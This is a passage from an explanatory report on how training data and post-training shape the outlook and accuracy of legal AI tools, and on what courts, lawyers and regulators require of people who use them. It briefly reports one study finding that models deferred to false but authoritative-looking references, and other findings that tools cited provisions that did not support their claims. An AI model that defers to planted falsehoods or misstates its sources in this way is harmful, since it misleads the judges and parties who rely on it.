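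Pretraining also explains differences between models that remain after identical post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, the scoring programs used in post-training. Developers build them from existing language models. Two of the reward models had the same developer and preference data, but one was built from Llama and the other from Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

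Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was moderate (*d* of 0.40 to 0.43) and was already present in the two base models. The scores used in post-training can therefore carry a preference from pretraining, though this comparison can't show whether the training text caused it, because Meta's and Google's models also differ in other ways.

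This is one reason why "how much" has no simple answer. For a common form of post-training, Christian and colleagues give the formula

new probability = old probability × e^(*β* × reward) / *Z*,

where *β* sets how strongly the training follows the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When two answers compete, *Z* cancels out, so post-training multiplies the old odds by some factor.

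In the eviction example, the corpus and the raters each favoured "defaulted" by 4 to 1. Either influence alone would have raised the word's probability from 50 to 80 per cent, and together they raised it to 94. The two contributed equally in terms of odds. In percentage points, whichever influence is counted first is credited with 30 of the 44-point increase, and the other with 14.

The two factors are harder to separate in real systems because they are not independent. The reward may come from a model with its own pretraining, and the example answers often come from other models. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A base model that becomes neutral after training on those answers partly reproduces the results of OpenAI's earlier post-training.

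Outsiders cannot run the comparisons that would separate these influences in commercial models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects the choice of training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation of its answers, all at once. Even a full description of the pretraining corpus would leave much of a model's outlook unexplained. Two legal products built on the same base model could favor different sides in the same eviction case if their makers had trained them on different example answers.

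## Do specialised legal tools or rebalanced corpora remove the bias?

Specialised legal tools can reduce mistakes about the law, but there is little evidence that they remove worldview bias, and the court judgments they rely on also reflect a worldview. Rebalancing a corpus can shift the bias, but someone first has to decide what the right balance is. Nearly all the measurements are of accuracy, which varies widely between legal systems.

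### Where models know the law best

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models of the time about 15,000 American federal cases, 5,000 from each level of court. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent. The models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on trial courts. Among the regional appeals courts, they did best on those that cover California and New York. Dahl and colleagues warn of a legal "monoculture", in which users everywhere receive the law of a few prominent courts. Prominence does not fully explain the results, though, because among the appeals courts the models did worst on the one for Washington, D.C., which lawyers consider highly influential.

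Newer models do much better on questions about Colombian law. Arevalo-Robles and Castellanos-Cortés (2024), in *¿Cuánto sabe la inteligencia artificial sobre derecho colombiano?*, gave three chatbots 237 questions from a university's final law examination. All three fell just short of the 60 per cent pass mark, and ChatGPT 4 did best with 59 per cent. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 later models on different questions, without letting them search for sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

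Written answers were much weaker. No model averaged more than 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares each answer with an expert's. Only 53.2 per cent of the numbered provisions the models cited were correct, and most of the others were real provisions that didn't support the point. For GPT-5.4, 90.3 per cent were correct.

When the models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than Gemini alone. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's therefore gives a lawyer less assurance than it might seem.

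In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues compared places directly. They took 100 everyday legal problems from an online forum, removed any details that revealed the location, and asked three late-2024 models which law would apply in each of three cities. Lawyers then looked up every provision cited.

| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, housing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
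| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

The models cited the New South Wales tenancy statute 32 times and never gave a fully accurate reference and summary, though a minor error could be as small as a reference to the wrong subsection. Their error rate for Australia's federal employment statute was 39 per cent.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the web contains more text about the law of California, which has 39 million people, than about the law of New South Wales, which has 8 million. They could not check this against the companies' training data. California also puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier to learn. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. They made the most errors for Sydney, so the number of laws cannot explain the whole pattern.

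If a question names the law, the language it is asked in seems to matter little. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data protection law covered a given matter. The models were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and 7 to 40 per cent for the Saudi equivalent. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. The sample was small, because free services limit how many questions a user can ask, but the gap between the two laws is far too large to be chance.

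Language matters more when the question names no country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts. An immigrant who writes in their first language could therefore get a fluent answer based on the wrong country's rules.

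Models can also answer questions about each country's law correctly and still mix up the rules when dealing with several countries at once. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how Chinese, Californian and German law apply to the same facts, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 98.3 per cent of the questions about a single jurisdiction correctly. When it had to match conclusions to all three jurisdictions, it got every match right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with only 43.7 per cent for GPT-5.6.

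The single-jurisdiction score is probably too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which three other models had agreed. GPT-5.6's low score may partly reflect the format of its answers rather than confusion about the law, since it usually got either all three matches right or all three wrong.

### Training on a jurisdiction's own texts

One remedy is to continue a general model's pretraining on a country's statutes, judgments and legal commentary, as researchers did with Chinese news in the experiment described earlier. A developer can also fine-tune the model on example legal questions and answers. The Council of Europe prefers customised tools for courts, and these methods are one way to make them.

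Fine-tuning can make a small model competitive on a narrow set of tasks. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes Aalap, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Indian legal work. Its developers reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on parts of their evaluation, though GPT-3.5 is now very old.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on part of the *CrossLex* questions and tested them on the rest. Citations improved substantially, and the answers stayed accurate. No set of facts appeared in both the training and test questions, but the same 55 legal issues apparently did. A model could therefore have learned which provisions go with each issue without learning much more of the law. That would still be useful in a tool for routine cases, but the results provide little evidence of how the models would handle a new problem.

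Neither result shows whether legal training changes how a model describes the people in a case. Legal training adds to the associations from general pretraining without erasing them. A model's knowledge of a statute also goes out of date as soon as the legislature amends it, which is the main reason legal products look up the law when a user asks a question.

### Looking up the law

Legal retrieval tools rank passages in a database by keyword or by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and give the model only the top ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book examination. Retrieval should help most with obscure law, because the answer depends less on how often the training corpus mentioned a statute.

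Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three American products, whose makers had advertised that retrieval avoided or nearly eliminated hallucinations. Each product gave false information, or cited a source that did not support its statement, between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4, without a legal database, did worse. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. These results are from 2024, and current products may do better or worse.

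Retrieval is difficult in law because an overruled decision, or one from another state, can match the words of a question as closely as the decision that applies. In a trial run, for example, Lexis+ AI explained American abortion law using the test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

More recent academic tests have found modest gains from retrieval. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, reports that giving models any legal text raised their scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The version of the law they received mattered less. In *CrossLex*, a keyword search over the three jurisdictions' laws sometimes helped models choose better answers, but it did little to raise a score that also counted citations.

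A model can also give a retrieved text too little weight or too much. Magesh and colleagues warn that it may follow a general rule that was common in its training data even when the retrieved passage contains an exception. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) instead reports that models tended to trust false but authoritative-looking references that conflicted with what they had learned. The experiment with false social norms described earlier had a similar result. A court therefore cannot assume that an answer is right because the tool retrieved something, or that the model used what it retrieved.

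In Alrajeh's test, some deadlines existed only in the regulations made under the Saudi statute, but the models attributed them to the statute itself in six of nine answers. Alrajeh argues that retrieval will not fix this unless the database records which texts rank above others and which ones the legislature has amended or repealed. A simpler safeguard is software that checks every cited article against the official text before the user sees the answer. It would catch most invented citations, but not a slanted summary of a genuine provision.

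Retrieval also reproduces any bias in how its database selects and ranks judgments. Suppose that one in five of the relevant eviction judgments discusses why the tenant could not pay, and that the tool gives the model five judgments. If it chose them at random, the chance that none of the five discussed the reason would be 33 per cent (0.8⁵). A ranking that favours judgments containing the word "default" could make this more likely. The user would see five genuine authorities, all quoted correctly, and might reasonably conclude that the reason for non-payment rarely matters.

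### Why case law has an outlook of its own

Judgments are a poor sample of disputes. A hypothetical court receives 1,000 eviction claims a year. In 500 of them, the tenant does not appear and the judge orders the eviction without giving detailed reasons. The parties settle another 400. Of the 100 cases that go to a full hearing, 20 end in a written judgment, and the court publishes five of those judgments.

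A model trained on this court's published judgments learns from those five cases. They probably involve a disputed point of law and a tenant who had a lawyer, so the model learns little from them about the 500 tenants who never came to court. If a landlord cancelled the arrears in return for the keys, the corpus does not record that agreement. The numbers are invented, and real proportions differ between courts, but settlement and publication select cases in this way wherever judges do not write and publish full reasons for every claim.

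Publication practices vary too. US federal appeals courts mark most of their opinions as not for publication, but commercial databases carry many of them. Two companies building tools for the same country can therefore start from different collections of law.

The way judges write can also add to the bias, because a judgment usually sets out the facts that support its result. A decision for the landlord is therefore likely to emphasise the missed payments. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 sentences from such judgments to the earlier eviction corpus, and 900 of them say that the tenant "defaulted". The share of "defaulted" in the combined text rises from 80 to 85 per cent, so the tilt gets worse even though the new text is authoritative and relevant to the task.

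Older law can reflect values that courts have since abandoned. For much of American history, courts generally required tenants to keep paying rent even if the landlord failed to make repairs. A federal appeals court rejected that approach in *Javins v. First National Realty* in 1970, and many states did the same. A citation service can warn a lawyer that a later court has overruled a particular case, but it cannot mark every older judgment that treats a lease mainly as a transfer of land and holds the tenant responsible for the home's condition.

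Models don't learn every period equally well. Dahl and colleagues found that models erred least often on Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1969, and most often on the oldest and newest decisions. A model with this pattern may describe the law of the 1960s more accurately than current law.

### Changing the mix

A developer who notices such an imbalance can remove some documents from the corpus, add others or repeat scarce ones. In the original eviction example, including each of the 200 "could not pay" sentences four times would make that phrase as common as "defaulted".

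However, repetition still gives the model only 200 different descriptions of tenants who could not pay, and the model may memorise their details. Post-training can also undo the change if the raters favour "defaulted".

Rebalancing looks more promising for gaps in knowledge. If a small country's law makes up 0.01 per cent of a corpus, repeating it ten times raises its share to only about 0.1 per cent, so other subjects lose almost none of their share. Curran and colleagues cite research in which models made more errors about things their training data rarely mentioned, which suggests the extra copies could help. But repetition cannot add judgments a court never put online.

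The earlier experiment with documents about well-behaved AI systems showed that the pretraining mix can affect behaviour. To test whether this holds for law, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of, say, Australian tenancy law. Researchers would then have to compare how the models describe the parties, as well as whether they state the rules correctly.

Even a successful experiment would not settle what the mix should be. An equal split between "defaulted" and "could not pay" is easy to calculate, but it is correct only if equality is the right goal. A developer might instead try to match the true proportion of tenants who cannot pay, the proportion in court records, or the distinctions in the current statute, and each of these goals would produce a different corpus.

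### The dispute over neutrality

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells US federal agencies how to carry out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to factual questions to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

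Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for documents such as the usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and they may ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memorandum does not specifically call for the proportions of different texts in the corpus. It covers executive agencies, not the courts, and expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes both principles as rules that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.

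The case for this policy depends on two assumptions, that buyers and sellers can tell facts from ideology and that deliberate slanting by developers is a serious danger. The second is reasonable, since 200 dry answers about economics were enough to shift GPT-4.1's views on other subjects. A government also has a good reason not to buy a tool that covertly favours one party.

Much of the tilt in a corpus is unintentional. To correct it, a developer has to decide deliberately what a balanced answer looks like, and critics can call that decision ideological. Leaving the tilt alone would avoid an intentional judgment but would not make the model neutral. The memorandum also directs agencies to write contracts that they can terminate if a seller refuses to correct violations, which gives the government of the day considerable influence over what counts as neutral.

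Others argue that no selection of text can be neutral, so developers should document their choices or offer more than one perspective. Wang and Suresh draw on this argument when they write that alignment should not "collapse diverse users into a single dominant worldview". They recommend that a chatbot ask which country the user means, or else state which country its answer covers.

This argument assumes that every way of choosing text favours somebody, and that readers can allow for a perspective once they know about it. The evidence on filters and corpus weights supports the first assumption. The second is less certain, because a judge who knows that a corpus was mostly American still does not know how that affected a particular paragraph.

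A more serious problem with offering several perspectives is that someone still has to choose which ones to include. And some questions have one right answer. If a statute requires 30 days' notice, a tool should not present a landlord's claim that 14 days is enough as an equally valid view of the law.

Both positions favour disclosure and allow a model to argue for a side when the user asks, so they are closer in practice than the politics suggests. They differ most over what a model should do by default. For a court, the right default depends partly on the kind of statement. The notice period in an eviction summary should come from the current statute, and someone should check it. If the parties disagree about why the rent went unpaid, it is the judge's job to choose between their accounts, so the summary should give both and attribute each one.

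## What duty do judges and other professionals have to know about the data?

Judges who use an AI tool generally have to check what it writes before relying on it. Far fewer rules require them to find out what data the tool learned from. Colombia's Constitutional Court stated a duty to do so in 2024, in a case about an autistic child's medical fees. The EU's AI Act assigns most of the work on data to developers. Most guidance for judges contains little more than a warning that the data may be poor.

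The two duties help judges find different faults. Checking a summary against the file will expose a wrong date but can miss a slant. A judge who knows something about the tool's data, or about how the tool has described similar cases, has a reason to look for a slant.

### Four questions to ChatGPT

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) sets out the facts of the Colombian case, using invented names for the family. Blanca, a single mother in Cartagena living in extreme poverty, asked her health insurer in August 2022 to stop charging fees for her son Emilio's care. She also wanted it to pay for transport to his therapy. She then brought a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect fundamental rights, and won in December. The insurer appealed.

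The appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. He first stated his conclusion, cited the applicable constitutional provisions and a 2016 precedent about a similar child, and found that the fees were a barrier to Emilio's treatment. He then announced that he would use AI to extend his arguments. He asked the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant such claims, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. He copied the answers into the judgment, and all four supported the mother.

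The Constitutional Court selected the case for review and, on its own initiative, examined whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided the appeal. Due process in Colombia includes a decision by the competent judge, genuine reasons and a proper assessment of the evidence. The court said that the judge must be human. On 2 August 2024 it held that the judge had respected due process because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It left the ruling on the fees in place and widened the order on transport.

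This reasoning depends on the order of events, which the court established from the layout of the judgment and the judge's sworn testimony. Another judge could consult a chatbot first and then write up the reasons in the traditional order. The test is sensible in principle, but outsiders will rarely be able to apply it.

The court also criticised the judge. ChatGPT had attributed the fee exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that does not regulate the matter. The judge had written that he corroborated the information, yet the wrong law appeared in his judgment.

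A little over a year after the appeal, three members of the court's staff asked ChatGPT 3.5 the questions again. One used the judge's wording, one claimed to be a Colombian labour judge and one claimed to be a Colombian law student. The appeal judge had received the answer to the first question that autistic children were exempt. This time, the staff member who used the judge's wording got the answer that it depended on the country, and the supposed labour judge got the answer that it could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The court concluded that a judge who copies out the questions and answers has given only a partial account of how the tool was used.

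That conclusion is reasonable, but the test cannot show how much of the difference came from the context, because the staff reported one answer per version and sampling alone can change an answer. The court also treated ChatGPT's statements about its own limits as evidence of those limits. This evidence is weak, since the program generates those statements the same way it generates statements about Colombian law.

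### What the Colombian court requires

The Corte Constitucional connected training data with two parts of due process, sound reasons and impartiality. Poor data can lead a tool to produce false statements, and a decision based on them may be invalid because its reasons are false. Data can also affect impartiality, because a tool's biases may favour one party without the judge noticing. Two civil-society groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, had told the court that a model might favour North American or European case law simply because its data contained more of it. The court accepted that this could affect fundamental rights. Later research on models' tendency to default to an American perspective makes the concern plausible, although little of it tested how models choose between bodies of case law.

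The court therefore said that a judge must make sure the system learned from data that is recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia, and must mention in the decision any inconsistency. It said ChatGPT 3.5 did not meet this standard. Before using any tool, judges should know who developed it, how it works and what its limitations are. The court wants the judicial system to prioritize tools whose training data has a known origin.

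The court also barred judges from asking a tool that lacks legal specialisation or official authorisation how to resolve a case. They may ask it descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but must treat the answers as risky and verify them. The court did not always meet this standard itself. It stated that around 62 per cent of online information is unreliable, unverified or possibly false, citing only the home page of Ireland's statistics office.

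The wording of the data duty makes its binding force on Colombian judges seem clearer than it is. In its formal orders, the court urged judges to evaluate their use of AI and told judicial staff to apply twelve principles, including transparency, verification and the prevention of bias. It also extended the ruling's effect beyond the parties to the case. But neither the twelve principles nor the court's list of ways a judge can breach legal duties when using AI includes the specific duty to ensure suitable training data. The list covers delegating reasoning to AI, concealing its use, failing to verify the information rigorously and failing to protect personal data.

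The court includes the duty to know about the data in its explanation of "responsibility." It ordered Colombia's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to respect that explanation in its guidelines, so the duty carries more weight than a passing remark. Still, a judge who disclosed using a tool and verified every statement, but knew nothing about its training data, could reasonably argue that there was no breach.

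In the guidelines it adopted in December 2024, *Agreement No. PCSJA24-12243*, the council acknowledged that generative tools may produce errors, prejudices and discriminatory biases. It added that a specialised knowledge base, combined with other tools and human or institutional supervision, could partly or fully overcome some limitations, though the evidence on legal retrieval supports "partly" better than "fully".

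### What other courts tell their judges

The closest European counterpart comes from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), whose *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) offer practical advice to judges and the authorities that run courts. In an October 2025 survey, 46 per cent of the 33 responding countries reported that their courts used generative AI. Of those countries, 74 per cent reported standard products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and 52 per cent reported customised ones.

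CEPEJ wants models to be trained on each jurisdiction's own legal texts, with their information sources, criteria and methods thoroughly documented. The judge's own role under the guidelines is to review every output before using it, question it, look for bias, and understand where such models tend to fail. CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge who is impressed by a tool stops consulting the original case-law databases and the documents in the file.

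This division of work seems right, because a court authority can demand information in a contract, while an individual judge has no such bargaining power. But if the authority buys a tool without obtaining documentation, the judge still has to look for biases without knowing which ones the data makes likely.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, assumes that judges will often know little about the tools they use. It tells them that a tool's data may include misinformation and selective or outdated material, and that its "view" of the law often relies heavily on American and historic law. It adds that AI output "will inevitably reflect errors and biases in its training data", and that judges should bear in mind the need to correct this. They must check information for accuracy before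 relying on it, and must always read the underlying documents.

The English guidance does not tell judges to investigate an AI's training data. It advises them against using AI for legal research they cannot verify independently, and against using public chatbots for legal analysis. It also says that judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A tenant in an English case might therefore never learn that a chatbot had summarised the file, and so could not object to the summary. In Colombia, judges who use AI must tell the parties and explain how they used it.

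UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) have the broadest geographical reach. They contain 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. An audit usually needs records that only the developer or the court authority holds, so the auditability principle applies mainly to institutions.

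Lack of training is a more immediate problem. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 44 per cent of judicial operators already used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent reported that their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training.

UNESCO's guidelines do not bind judges unless a national authority adopts rules based on them. With UNESCO's support, Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted AI rules that, among other things, require disclosure when AI influences judicial processes (Digital Watch, *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*).

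American state courts also mix rules with advice. California's Rule 10.430, in effect since September 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy for it. The policy must direct users to take reasonable steps to verify the material and to remove biased content. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are doing work other than deciding cases. For deciding cases, a separate standard only recommends similar precautions. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's 2025 policy, users should also understand the particular tool before they use it. Neither state specifically requires a judge to examine training data.

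| Source | Legal force | Duty concerning outputs | Duty concerning training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corte Constitucional, Colombia | Court ruling, partly worded as an appeal to judges | Verify the information and disclose the use of AI | Make sure the data is recent, sufficient and locally relevant |
| CEPEJ | Advice | Review every output and look for bias | Authorities should prefer local legal data and documented sources |
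| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, England and Wales | Official guidance | Check accuracy and read the underlying documents | Be aware of likely gaps and biases |
| California | Binding rule for court policies; advisory standard for deciding cases | Take reasonable steps to verify and to remove bias | None specifically |

### The AI Act's division of labour

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This category does not cover purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments before publication. The Act also exempts some preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision. A developer might rely on this exemption for a tool that summarises case files, but a summary that affects which facts a judge reads first could easily influence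 the outcome.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the duties and their timing. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. The duties for judicial and other high-risk systems in the same list now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026.

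| Provision | Who has the duty | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, in its present, weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | Manage the quality of the data and examine it for harmful bias | From 2 December 2027 |
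| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system | From 2 December 2027 |

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now have to help staff develop it but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as the German education platform AI Campus explains in *EU AI Act* (2026). A court authority could meet this duty by offering suitable training, even if some judges learned little from it. The article also has no specific provision on knowing what is in a particular corpus.

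Besides setting the general standard of relevance and representativeness described earlier, Article 10 requires developers to document choices such as where the data came from and how they prepared it. They must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. For a tool used in Portuguese courts, that should rule out relying on Brazilian law merely because more of it is available in Portuguese.

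Developers must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A general bias in favour of landlords would fall under this duty only if it had one of those effects, for instance by undermining a fair trial.

Most legal tools use a general model that another company trained, so the tool's developer has duties concerning a corpus it did not collect. The AI Act requires the general model's developer to give companies building on it some information about the type and origin of the data and how it was selected. This information may go beyond the public summary, but it does not include access to the text itself. A company can test its own tool on Portuguese cases, but it usually has to trust the model developer's description of the pretraining corpus.

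Article 26 requires the deployer, usually a court authority rather than an individual judge, to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. Input data is what the system receives to produce an answer, so it probably includes documents the system retrieves. A court that chooses the judgments in a tool's database could therefore have to consider whether they give a fair picture of the law. The article does not require the court to examine the pretraining corpus.

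The law is less clear for a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on what its developer intended it for. An organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the developer's duties. A court authority that formally adopted a general chatbot for legal research might therefore have to comply with Article 10 without access to most of the data. It is uncertain how regulators would apply this to one judge's informal use.

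The European Union now also allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission. A court authority could use it to compare a tool's summaries of cases involving different ethnic groups, but it is not obliged to do so.

### Two cases about other kinds of tool

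Courts have already heard cases about public bodies that relied on tools without knowing enough about them. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales examined a police force's use of live facial recognition software, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities.

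Facial recognition systems also learn from data, and an unbalanced set of faces can make a system less accurate for some groups. An expert for Bridges could not say whether this had happened, because the manufacturer treated the training data as commercially confidential. The court found no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it held that the police force had breached the public sector equality duty. This statutory duty requires public bodies to consider equality when exercising their functions, and the force had never tried to establish, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. The court found the manufacturer's secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. It also held that having an officer review each match before acting on it was not enough to meet the duty.

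*Bridges* strongly supports requiring public bodies to investigate a tool before using it, but it applies to judges only in part. The equality duty does not cover judicial functions, so it would not govern a judge who used a chatbot while writing a judgment, though it would apply to the Ministry of Justice when choosing a tool for the courts. The duty concerns characteristics such as race, sex, disability and religion, so a bias towards landlords would not in itself trigger it. The court did not insist on access to the training data, since independent testing could also have informed the police.

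In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and statistical tests that Canada's prison service used to assess matters such as the risk of reoffending. The tests' developers had validated them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible.

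The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that this duty applied to the validity of the prison service's tests, rejecting the service's argument that it concerned only records. The service had breached the statute because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tests without adequate research. Ewert did not have to prove that the tests were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. But he lost his constitutional claims, so the case does not establish a general constitutional right to validated tools.

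The statute in *Ewert* applies only to the prison service, but its logic, that a result from one population is poor evidence about another, suits AI well. A legal tool's good score on Californian questions would give a Sydney court little evidence of how well the tool handles the New South Wales tenancy statute. The comparison is weaker for summaries, because no later event shows how much prominence a summary should have given to a tenant's lost job, whereas researchers can check a risk score against later convictions. A court would have to decide what counts as a fair summary before it could validate a tool that writes summaries.

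### Lawyers and clinicians

Lawyers' duties resemble those of English judges more than those of Colombian judges. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies the association's model ethics rules to generative AI, says that lawyers need not become AI experts but must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use. It also warns that limited, outdated or biased training data can lead to unreliable or discriminatory results. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers are bound by the rules that each state has adopted.

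Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not have to read every remaining contract in full. This testing is a practical substitute for knowing what is in the training data, provided that the sample resembles the remaining contracts. Results from commercial leases would be a poor guide to how accurately the tool summarizes tenants' witness statements.

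Lawyers also have a duty of candour to the court, so they must correct false citations and misleading statements in their filings. They may argue for one side, so some slant is acceptable in a brief but not in a judge's summary. But a lawyer for a tenant has a strong professional reason to notice when an AI tool keeps describing the client from the landlord's point of view.

In medicine, the World Health Organization (WHO) has directed its guidance on the same problem mainly at governments, developers and health services. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, it warned that systems trained mostly on data from people in rich countries may work poorly for people elsewhere. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text and other kinds of data, covers biased training data and the risk that clinicians will overlook errors because they trust a system too much. The WHO recommended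 that governments require independent audits of widely used systems after their release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

This guidance is also advisory, although a clinician's ordinary legal duty of care still applies. It is reasonable to expect a hospital to ask whether anyone has tested the system on patients like its own, and to expect a doctor to notice when a patient falls outside the group tested. Doctors can't be expected to audit the training data themselves, because they don't have time to do so while seeing patients.

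### Can anyone have a duty to assess undisclosed data?

Taken literally, the Colombian duty would be impossible to fulfil for most commercial chatbots. A judge cannot inspect a closed corpus, and published summaries of training data are usually too vague to show whether the corpus represents the judge's country well. Under an old legal maxim, nobody is bound to do the impossible. It could also be unfair to discipline a judge for failing to obtain information that the developer refuses to give anyone.

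The usual reply is that the judge doesn't have to use the tool, but anyone who relies on a tool must first have adequate grounds for trusting it. A person who can't find out whether a lift is safe has no duty to repair it, but can take the stairs instead. *Bridges* supports this reply, because the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the police from their duty.

The reply works well when judges have a real choice about using AI. CEPEJ says judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and depart from them without having to justify it. But it also says judges should not need to activate a system themselves, and procedural law should determine its use in advance. If the court's software automatically adds a summary to every file, a judge may see it before deciding whether to trust it. In that case, the authority that installed the software should have the duty to investigate its training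 data.

Declining to use a tool also has drawbacks. A court with a large backlog may take longer to hear a tenant's case, and a judge working alone can also overlook facts. The Corte Constitucional recognised the pressure on Colombian courts but did not accept efficiency as an excuse for unverified text. It added that searching with an unspecialised tool and then verifying everything could take more work than it saved. For legal research, at least, courts that decline to use the tool may therefore lose less time than its speed suggests.

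A strict duty to know the training data would prohibit too much. A judge does not need to know what share of the corpus is Colombian before asking a program to find spelling mistakes, and the Colombian court allows AI to correct and summarise texts under human supervision. For riskier tasks, even full disclosure of the data would not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict from a corpus how a model will describe a particular tenant. Local tests of the finished tool may be more informative than a long list of its sources.

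A more defensible duty is to have evidence suited to the task, from either the data or relevant tests, and not to use the tool for that task without it. Court authorities should collect most of this evidence, since they can negotiate with developers and pay for testing. It is reasonable to expect an individual judge to ask whether the evidence exists. If it does not, a judge in a rent dispute might still have the tool list the dates of missed payments, then check each date against the landlord's records, but should not rely on the tool to summarise why the tenant stopped paying.

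## Can a court rely on a model as evidence or as a guide to ordinary meaning?

A judge can use a model's answer to notice a possible meaning of a word, but experiments give little reason to treat the answer as a measurement of how people use the word. When a party offers a model's output to prove a disputed fact, the output should meet at least the standard for human expert testimony. American rule-makers have been working for three years to put that standard in writing and have not finished.

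### A trampoline and an armed robbery

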